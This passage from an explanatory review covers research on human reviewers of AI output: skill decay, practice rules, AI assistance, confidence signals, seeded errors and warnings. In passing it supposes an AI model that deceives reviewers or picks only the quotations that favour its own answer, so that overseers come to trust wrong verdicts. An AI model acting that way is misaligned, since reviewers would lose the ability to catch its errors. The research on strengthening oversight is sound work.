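The strong checker's row follows from the formula. While the checker works, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is about 4.09 and the catch rate is 99.3%. When the checker fails, d′² falls to 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73, so d′ is about 0.85 and the catch rate is 21.5%.

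These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the strength of the checkers without estimating them from data, and a "period" has no fixed length.

The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of undetected errors. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one, so buying the strong checker is sensible. During failures, however, it misses 41.3% of errors with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. If rare failures could be catastrophic, minimising the average is the wrong goal. Maintaining enough skill to catch at least half of the errors at any time would raise the organisation's costs by about 15% with the strong checker.

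Training takes time, so promising to retrain people after a failure does not solve the problem. Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. They must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, to stay good enough until the training takes effect. The organisation could also temporarily reject more work. If it accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, reviewers who had relied on the strong checker would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% at the start of a failure.

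The model assumes that people and the checker are partial substitutes. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for instance by raising warnings that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could justify more training. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. If the checker deteriorates unnoticed, as the AI did for most participants in the heart-sound experiment, nobody starts rebuilding the lost skill. Gan and Gan acknowledge that no study isolates the causal chain from less practice to worse unaided checking.

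### Compulsory practice

Regulators in some industries require people to practise whether or not their employers find it worthwhile. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots:

- A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. One who falls short has to complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before resuming work.
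- Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.
- An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

Reactor operators may gain little experience of emergencies on ordinary shifts, so the simulator exercises address Bainbridge's problem more directly than the shifts do. The rule for pilots requires a certain amount of recent practice but doesn't set a standard of performance.

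Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than they retained the cognitive skills needed to fly manually. The second finding is a warning for reviewers, whose work is almost entirely cognitive. But both studies were observational, and pilots who fly more may differ in other ways.

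Encouraging people to practice a skill is not enough if nobody records whether they do. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually.

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent when the AI does the routine work. They propose borrowing from the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervised work for reviewers who fall below the minimum. The minimum would depend on the share of errors that reviewers need to catch, rather than being a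 fixed number of hours.

Nobody has tested such a scheme on reviewers of AI work, and it could fail. If AI caused the decline in the Polish study, it did so even though the doctors regularly worked without it. Practice without AI might need feedback or consequences to keep people trying.

A gradual loss would also be hard to detect. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases would measure d′² with a standard error of about 0.8 for reviewers who had worked with the medium checker. Without practice or training, those reviewers' d′² would fall by only about 0.37 in one period. An organisation would need much larger tests, longer gaps between them or pooled results from many reviewers to distinguish a real decline from chance variation.

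## Do AI assistants make human reviewers more accurate?

AI assistants tend to make reviewers more accurate where the AI is right and less accurate where it is wrong. Average accuracy can therefore stay about the same while reviewers catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. This pattern appears in a collection of more than 35,000 judgements covering two forms of assistance. In a fact-checking experiment, showing reviewers search results and quotations without the AI's verdict helped them, but the benefit disappeared in a later round, after they had practised.

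### When two judges can beat one

A person and a model are complementary if they are more accurate together than either is alone. For this to happen, they have to make different mistakes, and something has to tell whose answer to use when they disagree. Shi and colleagues measure how different the mistakes are with two shares of all items:

Opportunity = share of items where the person is right and the AI is wrong

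Risk = share of items where the person is wrong and the AI is right

The table shows these shares for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and unassisted people. The human answer to each item is the most common answer among three raters.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

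Always using the AI's answer gives 65.3% accuracy. Always using the human's answer instead would correct the AI on 12.7% of items but introduce errors on 15.5%, giving 62.5% accuracy. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either judge has it, would reach 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

This potential depends on how often both judges are wrong on the same item, as well as on their individual accuracies. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0% of items, and perfect selection between their answers would have reached 87.0% accuracy. Both were wrong on 22.0%, which lowered the ceiling by nine points to 78.0%.

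A less accurate partner can be more useful than a more accurate one. On most sets of questions, people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did, although Gemini was more accurate than people overall. On the items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, choosing perfectly between Sonnet's and people's answers would have given 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini.

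The opportunity to improve on the AI can't exceed its error rate, so an AI that is right 95% of the time leaves at most five percentage points to gain. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. Their 12.7% figure therefore shows what is possible on tasks that are hard for a model, but it is weak evidence about routine review.

### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

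The full study has 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. For some items, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, or whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously. Other items tested factual knowledge, cultural knowledge or reasoning. Three people judged each item without help, and three others judged it with each form of assistance.

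In one form of assistance, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from just taking its top answer. In the other form, Gemini split the item into smaller questions. It filled in its high-confidence answers, which raters could edit, and left the rest blank.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
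|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, without and with help | 62.5%, 61.7% | 62.5%, 64.5% |
| Accuracy where that model was wrong, without and with help | 36.7%, 20.6% | 36.2%, 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where that model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changes because gains on items the model got right offset losses on items it got wrong. The losses matter more for oversight, since an organisation that already has the model's answer needs people to correct its mistakes. When people see candidate answers, the share of items that the model gets wrong and they get right falls from 12.7% to about 7.1% (0.347 × 0.206). Even a perfect selector between the model's answers and theirs would then reach only about 72.4% accuracy, down from 78.0%.

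Assisted raters also missed more unsafe plans on the robot tasks. Unassisted raters judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for the group shown candidate answers and 84.9% for the group given smaller questions. The assisted groups were more accurate on safe plans, so they were more inclined to approve plans whether or not they were safe.

Showing raters alternatives did little to help them notice when the model's top candidate was wrong. On the deception items, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Splitting the work into smaller questions did not keep raters thinking for themselves either. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly looked over its answers.

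In one item, raters judged which of two replies a user had preferred after expressing worry that streaming had changed the art of writing. All three unassisted raters chose correctly. The assisted raters also saw Gemini's smaller questions, with answers that favoured the other reply, including on which was better overall. All three chose wrongly, although they took between 57 and 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for the unassisted raters. Shi and colleagues picked this example because the effect was large, but it shows how a procedure that looks like careful analysis can steer raters towards the answer it supplies.

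These comparisons are observational, so they do not prove that assistance caused the losses. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of random assignment. The unassisted group on the robot tasks had only 11 people. Each form of assistance also came from a different model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

Another limitation is that "where the model was wrong" refers to the model's answer when it worked alone, which may differ from the advice a rater saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models working alone could search the web, but the assistants could not. The 26.3-point drop in accuracy on the factual questions with candidate answers may therefore reflect poor advice from an assistant without web access more than any general danger of assistance. Still, with both forms of help, raters became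 more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were adopting its answers.

### Letting confidence decide

Since perfect selection is impossible in practice, researchers look for a signal that shows when to prefer the human answer. The obvious candidate is the AI's confidence. The rule is to keep the AI's answer when it is confident and use the human answer otherwise, which changes accuracy by:

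Gain = share of items given to people × (human accuracy on them − AI accuracy on them)

The rule worked in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). People and an AI checker judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the checker's confidence. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time.

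On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human answers there gives:

Gain = (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 points

Combined accuracy was 89.3%, significantly better than the checker alone.

In contrast, Shi and colleagues found almost no average gain across 260 combinations of task, confidence signal, rescaling method and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better judge in each pair, human or model.

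Part of the problem is that neither the models' stated confidence nor agreement among the human raters distinguishes right answers from wrong ones well. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for rater agreement, where 0.5 is chance. A selection rule has to compare two such signals, and an error in either can make it choose the wrong answer.

Low confidence shows that an item is hard for the AI, but the item may be just as hard for people. When Sonnet's five answers to a question were split, people won more of the disagreements on cultural questions (33 to 17), but Sonnet won more on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11).

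Confident mistakes are worse still, because the rule never passes them to a person. In 39 cases on the unsafe robot tasks, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and predict whether a person or an AI should answer it. That method and selection by confidence both missed the same 59% or so of the useful human corrections on the robot, deception and sabotage tasks, but only 3% to 4% on the others.

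### Why the two studies differ

The gap between the studies is smaller than it appears from their headlines. Across all the test items, the best rule that Shi and colleagues tried with Sonnet and unassisted people reached 68.0% accuracy, one point above Sonnet alone. Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points. On Shi and colleagues' factual questions, the task most like Jain and colleagues', selection raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2%. Selection added almost nothing with Gemini, which scored 89.2% on those questions by itself.

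The average of −0.3 points also uses a demanding comparison, because the better judge varied from task to task. On the robot tasks, people scored 84.7% and Sonnet 78.3%, but the best rule reached only 79.3% because it kept selecting Sonnet's answers. Ignoring the confidence ratings and always using the human answer would have been more accurate there.

Several differences in design probably favoured Jain and colleagues. Their study had one task, on which the checker's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and people could do their own online research when the checker was unsure. Shi and colleagues fitted each rule to several tasks at once, although the same level of confidence may mean different things in fact-checking and lie detection. They also measured agreement from five answers per item, while Jain and colleagues used up to 50, which allows much finer distinctions.

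Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the checker alone. But a developer who set the cut-off in advance, using other data, would probably get a slightly smaller gain.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested which kind of assistance helps people with the sentences for which the checker's confidence was low. They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using separate groups averaging 72 people. The forms varied in whether they included search results, quotations from web pages, and the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence.

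| What people saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| All of these plus confidence | 84% | Worse |
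| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people everything helped most when the checker was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. A wrong verdict may still come with useful quotations, and people who have not seen the verdict can draw a different conclusion from them.

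The evidence for this format is promising but not strong. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, which is modest given that this was the only one of nine formats to succeed. Showing the verdict alone also helped when the verdict was right, and when it was wrong, accuracy fell somewhat but not significantly. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of a difference between quotations and the full output than between quotations and the verdict alone.

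In a further round, more people judged the 280 uncertain sentences using search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of them, which raised combined accuracy to 91.3%. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues compared it with unassisted judgements from the first round. They acknowledge that practice could explain some of the improvement.

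Reviewers seem to improve with practice. Unassisted people from the same pool were right 75.1% of the time on the full set of sentences in the first round and 82.7% in the last. By the last round, search results and quotations no longer helped reviewers significantly, and showing them the full output with the verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no assistance. Selection by confidence still worked, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%. An assistant that helps new reviewers may therefore need to be changed or removed as they improve.

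### Can reviewers beat simple deference?

A reviewer who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, without checking any of them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used this as the baseline in two experiments on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

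In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then gave a final answer. The instructions suggested ways to expose mistakes, such as restarting the conversation and asking about the same fact again. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

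People's accuracy rose from about 55% when working alone to 71% after talking to the model, but this was significantly worse than the 75% they would have achieved by accepting its original answers. The conversations had mostly persuaded people that the model's answer was right, raising the average probability they gave it from 53% to 81%.

Half of the participants first read two arguments from the model, one for each answer. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but this finding was exploratory, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Their Brier scores were slightly worse because, according to Recchia and colleagues, the other group agreed more confidently with the model, which was usually right. Deference can therefore make reviewers look better calibrated even when it stops them noticing mistakes.

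Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the participant was right although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer by combining several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions helps when a model is inconsistent, but it would fail with a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

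### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on similar subjects. After seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning, they were asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using other AI tools. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

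Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, about the same as the AI's 75%. People had up to 20 minutes for research but did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. The list also made them more hesitant about the AI's right answers without making them more sceptical of its wrong ones. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead someone towards the truth.

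People became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. A wrong answer often contains true statements, such as a legal rule that the AI describes correctly and then misapplies. Confirming the true statements could reassure a reviewer without exposing the mistake. Some increase in confidence may still be reasonable, because research that finds no problem is weak evidence that there is none. But research should also help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones, and here it did not make them more accurate than the AI.

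The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong answers. In the earlier group, which had no bonus, people with the list did significantly worse than those without it, while in the later group there was no significant difference.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50.0% and 58.3%. Seeing AI answers that were right 75% of the time seems to have moved people's accuracy towards 75%, which would raise the scores of weak researchers and lower those of strong ones. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the study did not assign them at random.

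These results seem to contradict an experiment from 2022 in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model beat both the people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and guesses the others, while the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question:

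Person alone: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%

Person who defers when unsure: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%

The pair beats both judges although nobody has checked the model's reasoning. If the model improves to 99%, the person adds only 0.3 points.

The evidence that people used this strategy is indirect. On general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. There was no such difference on reading questions. Question difficulty could also explain the general-knowledge result, because people might talk longer about harder questions and still get them wrong.

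Recchia and colleagues stress that their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Both models are several generations old. But comparing assisted reviewers with simply deferring to the AI remains useful for any newer assistant, because a reviewer can do much better with the assistant than without it and still be no more accurate than the AI alone.

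### Showing how sure the AI is

Another way to help reviewers is to show them the AI's confidence, so they know where to check more carefully. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when this information is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that answered half of the puzzles correctly, whereas people in a pilot study had solved about 26%.

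On eight puzzles, right advice had a high-confidence label and wrong advice had a low-confidence label. On seven, the labels were reversed. The remaining five had medium-confidence labels.

| | Label matched the advice | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias index | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias index | 0.54 | 6.29 |

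The automation bias index compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept their answer. The conservatism index compares how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice with how often they accepted it. A conservatism index of 6.29 means that rejection was much more common, so people lost much of the benefit the AI could have provided when its advice was underconfident.

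The experiment by Fregosi and colleagues is closer to a test of discrimination than of calibration, although they call its two conditions calibrated and miscalibrated. The labels either separated right advice from wrong advice or misled people, while real confidence scores fall between these extremes. All participants also saw the same advice on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles could account for some of the gap.

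People seem to have judged the advice largely by how confident it sounded. On a scale of 1 to 4, they rated its usefulness at 2.48 when the label said high confidence and 1.87 when it said low. Whether the label matched the advice made much less difference, with ratings of 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't.

Earlier work also suggests that people rarely notice misleading confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024), only 26% of participants recognised when an AI was overconfident. Participants using the overconfident AI relied on it wrongly at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for those using a well-calibrated one. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that displaying an AI's confidence did not improve people's calibration about their own answers or directly increase their accuracy. A confidence score can help reviewers decide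 which answers to examine, but it does not help them find the errors.

### Help that informs and help that replaces judgement

AI help informs reviewers' judgement if it gives them something to reason with, and replaces it if it gives them a conclusion to adopt. The best way to tell which is happening is to measure reviewers' accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong. Informative help should raise that accuracy, or at least not lower it. Help that replaces judgement will lower it, even though it raises accuracy on the items the AI gets right.

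By that standard, search results with quotations have worked best so far. A verdict given with reasoning or a confidence score mostly replaces the reviewer's own judgement, and so does a set of smaller questions with the answers already filled in. Asking reviewers to research a verdict they have already seen does not reliably lead them to judge independently. Having them record their own judgement first does not guarantee it either, since many doctors in the heart-sound experiment gave up correct diagnoses.

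Showing people arguments for both sides had mixed results. They seemed to help people notice GPT-3.5's mistakes and made no clear difference in the fact-checking experiment, but people made fewer corrections when Sonnet presented the arguments as candidate answers. The results may differ because people using GPT-3.5 could question it about the arguments, while the others could only read them. The fact-checkers also had twice as much text to read as with any other format, so some may have ignored it.

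Reviewers can still sensibly adopt the verdict of a more accurate AI, but their organisation should not then count their approval as a second check.

The quotations in the fact-checking experiment came word for word from web pages, but the AI chose them. An assistant that picked only quotations that favoured its own answer could mislead people without stating a conclusion, much as the AI in the number puzzle made people surer of wrong rules by showing them only sequences that fitted. Reviewers who rely on an AI to gather evidence therefore need it to look for evidence against the answer too, and they need a way to search for themselves.

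## Which measures keep a reviewer calibrated over a long session?

Nobody has shown that any measure keeps reviewers of AI work calibrated through a session of several hours. The best-supported measure is seeding errors, which means placing known faults among real items. The evidence for it comes from airport security and shows that seeding measures performance, but not that it improves performance. Warnings about AI error reduced mistakes in two short experiments and made no significant difference in a third. Most of the other measures are supported only by simulations or role play, or by no evidence at all.

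| Measure | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback | Tested on programmers reviewing AI-written code, without a comparison group | Someone has to know the right answer |
| Scored confidence and calibration training | Borrowed from research on quiz questions | Hundreds of practice answers |
| Seeded errors | Borrowed from airport screening | Making realistic faults and removing them afterwards |
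| Warnings about AI error | Tested on lay people checking an AI's recommendations | Possible distrust of good advice |
| Accountability for checking | Tested on people role-playing employees who check AI output | Blame, and perhaps needless rejections |
| Breaks and time limits | Borrowed from airport screening | Reviewing time |
| Rotation, workload caps and audits of approval runs | Only proposed for AI review | Extra staff and workplace surveillance |
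| Assigning cases by fatigue | Tested on simulated people | Less human judgement late in a session |
| Machine checks of a written specification | Tested with simulated users | Writing the specification |

### Feedback and scored confidence

Reviewers can't correct their confidence unless they find out how often they were right. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught more silent defects after seeing their first results, though practice could explain the improvement, and their confidence hardly changed.

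Feedback is more useful if reviewers state a probability each time and receive a score for it. A proper scoring rule is one that gives people their best expected score when they report the confidence they really have. The Brier score is an example. If a verdict has a probability p of being right and the reviewer states r, then:

Expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

When the penalty is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, it is smallest on average if the stated confidence equals the verdict's actual chance of being right. For a verdict with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.25, and stating 70% gives 0.21. Using the unsquared gap would reward exaggeration, because stating 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30.

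A scoring rule gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly, but they may still overestimate how often they are right. Calibration training tries to correct this. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions with detailed feedback. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others, so reviewers should probably train on the kind of work they review.

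An organisation that rewards good Brier scores also has to track the catch rate, or it may reward people who approve everything. Financial rewards may not help much, since in the "I don't know" experiments, stakes barely lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers.

### Correcting a reviewer's confidence

An organisation can also correct a reviewer's confidence ratings without retraining the reviewer. For example, it could do this after the reviewer has given 200 verdicts at two levels of confidence and someone has established which were right.

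| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The organisation now treats "90% sure" as 70% and "60% sure" as 55%. On these verdicts, that removes the miscalibration and lowers the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.229.

The correction can't improve discrimination. All 100 verdicts at 90% now have a confidence of 70%, and the new number doesn't show which 30 were wrong. The order of the two groups also stays the same, so the AUROC remains 0.58. Improving it would take new information, such as a test result or a second opinion.

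Corrected confidence can still change decisions. A team that rechecks every verdict below 80% confidence would skip the first group before the correction and recheck it afterward.

The correction needs a fair amount of data. If a reviewer gives 50 verdicts at 90% confidence and 35 are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 56% to 81%. With 140 right out of 200, it narrows to between 63% and 76%.

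The training set also needs a realistic mix of good and faulty work. If a reviewer catches 60% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, about 70% of their approvals will be right in a training set where half the outputs are faulty. In daily work where 10% are faulty, about 96% will be right. A reviewer who learned from the training set to be 70% confident in their approvals would be badly underconfident at work.

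### Seeded errors in airport screening

In ordinary review, the right answer may take months to emerge, or never emerge. Seeded errors avoid this delay because the organisation already knows the answer. Researchers often plant errors to measure how well people review AI work, but the evidence on seeding errors as a routine part of a job comes from airports.

Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the system tells them whether they found a projected item, missed one or raised an alarm when nothing had been projected. If they found a projected item, they examine the bag again with the item removed from the image.

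Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projected items that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained one. The researchers wanted to know how many items it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones, which they expressed as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, then:

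New reliability = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

This standard formula fitted the airport's data well. In the first six months, scores needed 93 items per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, 159 to reach 0.8 and 357 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication and recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone's job. If reviewers of AI work differed from one another as much as these screeners did, the score of a reviewer who saw five seeded errors a day would take 32 working days to reach 0.8.

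The numbers needed had roughly doubled by the end of the four years, because screeners were catching so many projected items that their scores bunched near the top. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the pictures. The remedy is to replace easy items regularly, which makes seeding a continuing expense.

Scores on projected items also predicted performance on real ones. The airport ran covert tests in which people tried to smuggle weapons or dummy bombs past security, and screeners caught 79% of them. A screener whose score on projected items was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing such a test. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, perhaps because some projections look artificial. In earlier research the paper describes, screeners at one airport judged about a third of the images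 unrealistic.

The study supports using seeding as a measurement, but it does not show that this makes screeners better, because there was no comparison group that worked without seeding.

### Could seeding raise the catch rate?

Seeding might counter the prevalence effect by making faults less rare. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught about 10% of faults when 1% of outputs were faulty. Adding 100 seeded faults to 1,000 outputs would raise the faulty share to 10%. If the reviewer adjusted to that share and couldn't tell seeded faults from real ones, they would catch 46% of both. They would then find four or five of the ten real faults instead of one, but they would also have to read 100 extra items and would wrongly reject about 18 sound outputs.

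People seem to adjust how strict they are to how common targets are. In a simulated baggage-screening task, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (*Why stop after 20 minutes?*, 2020) found that the share of bags with a target shifted screeners' decision criterion. But a reviewer who knows that most faults are artificial has no reason to be stricter unless missing one has consequences, such as a poor score.

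Seeding can also falsely reassure reviewers. A screener who raises an alarm and learns that the system did not project a test image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend covert tests as well. A programmer who reports a suspicious line and hears that nobody planted it could make the same mistake.

### A seeded-error audit

Suppose an organisation plants 50 errors among a reviewer's work over several weeks, and the reviewer catches 30. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. In the same period, the reviewer catches 12 real errors. If real and seeded errors are equally hard to find, then:

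Real errors present = 12 ÷ 0.60 = 20

Real errors missed = 20 − 12 = 8

The ends of the interval give a range of about 5 to 14 missed errors. The uncertainty is wider than that, because luck also affects how many of the real errors the reviewer catches.

The assumption that seeded and real errors are equally hard to catch matters more than the interval. If the reviewer catches 60% of seeded errors but only 40% of real ones, 12 catches mean there were 30 real errors, of which the reviewer missed 18. The airport data suggest that the assumption is more likely to be wrong in this direction, so the estimate of 8 misses is probably too low. The best seeds may be faults that earlier reviewers missed and that were found later, because invented faults are likely to be more obvious.

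The audit should also include outputs that the organisation knows are good, so that it measures false alarms. The airport study could not calculate false-alarm rates because its system recorded only total rejections, many of them for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of liquid.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, proposes planting errors during AI review as well. They call these errors canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they did not test this. A single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer is getting worse, since one with a steady catch rate of 60% will miss two planted errors in a row 16% of the time. That is enough evidence to justify a break, which takes little time, but not retraining.

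Seeding also reveals little about one reviewer's decline within a single session. If the share of seeded errors the reviewer catches falls from 60% in the first half to 40% in the second, an organisation would need about 95 seeded errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. It would have to pool many sessions or reviewers to learn whether performance is worse in the last hour than in the first.

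### Warnings about AI error

Warnings are the easiest measure to apply. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments where people checked a simulated AI's recommendations while sorting images of tissue as healthy or diseased. Each sample had dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. The AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong about ten, always those with the same 60–40 split of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without it.

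In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment | Warning | Errors with the warning | Errors without it |
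|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

These are participants' error rates on the samples the AI got wrong, measured while they could see its recommendations. The warning made a significant difference in the first two experiments, though in the first experiment only during the second half of the assisted phase. Students who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of these samples. That rate was between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either.

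The third experiment casts doubt on how much a general warning helps. People who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of these samples, while participants who had read the warning and used the AI made errors eight times as often. A rough 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from 15 percentage points fewer errors to 9 points more, which includes both no benefit and the benefit of about 12 points found in the second experiment.

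After the AI was gone, people who had read the warning made errors on 15% of the samples of this type, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from absorbing the AI's bias, because only the group without the warning still did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. But this conclusion is tentative, because the groups with and without the warning did not differ significantly from each other.

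Knowing how often an AI errs doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from following its bad advice. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when it was 17%) and still followed its bad advice most often. The AI made all its errors on one type of sample. A warning that named the type might have worked better, because people would have known where to look, but none of the three experiments tested one.

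Warnings did not make students in the first experiment less accurate when the AI was right. But in other research the paper describes, a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. The second and third experiments lasted only about 14 minutes and gave the warning at the start, so they don't show whether people would still heed it in the fourth hour of a session.

### Making someone accountable

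People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify a verdict. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of them retail employees. Participants imagined a job in which they checked AI-generated text against known facts. In one experiment, they reviewed four social media posts for a clothes shop, two of which contained mistakes, such as a claim that the shop was open 24 hours a day. Some were told that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others were told that they only had to do a basic check and that no manager would look at the posts.

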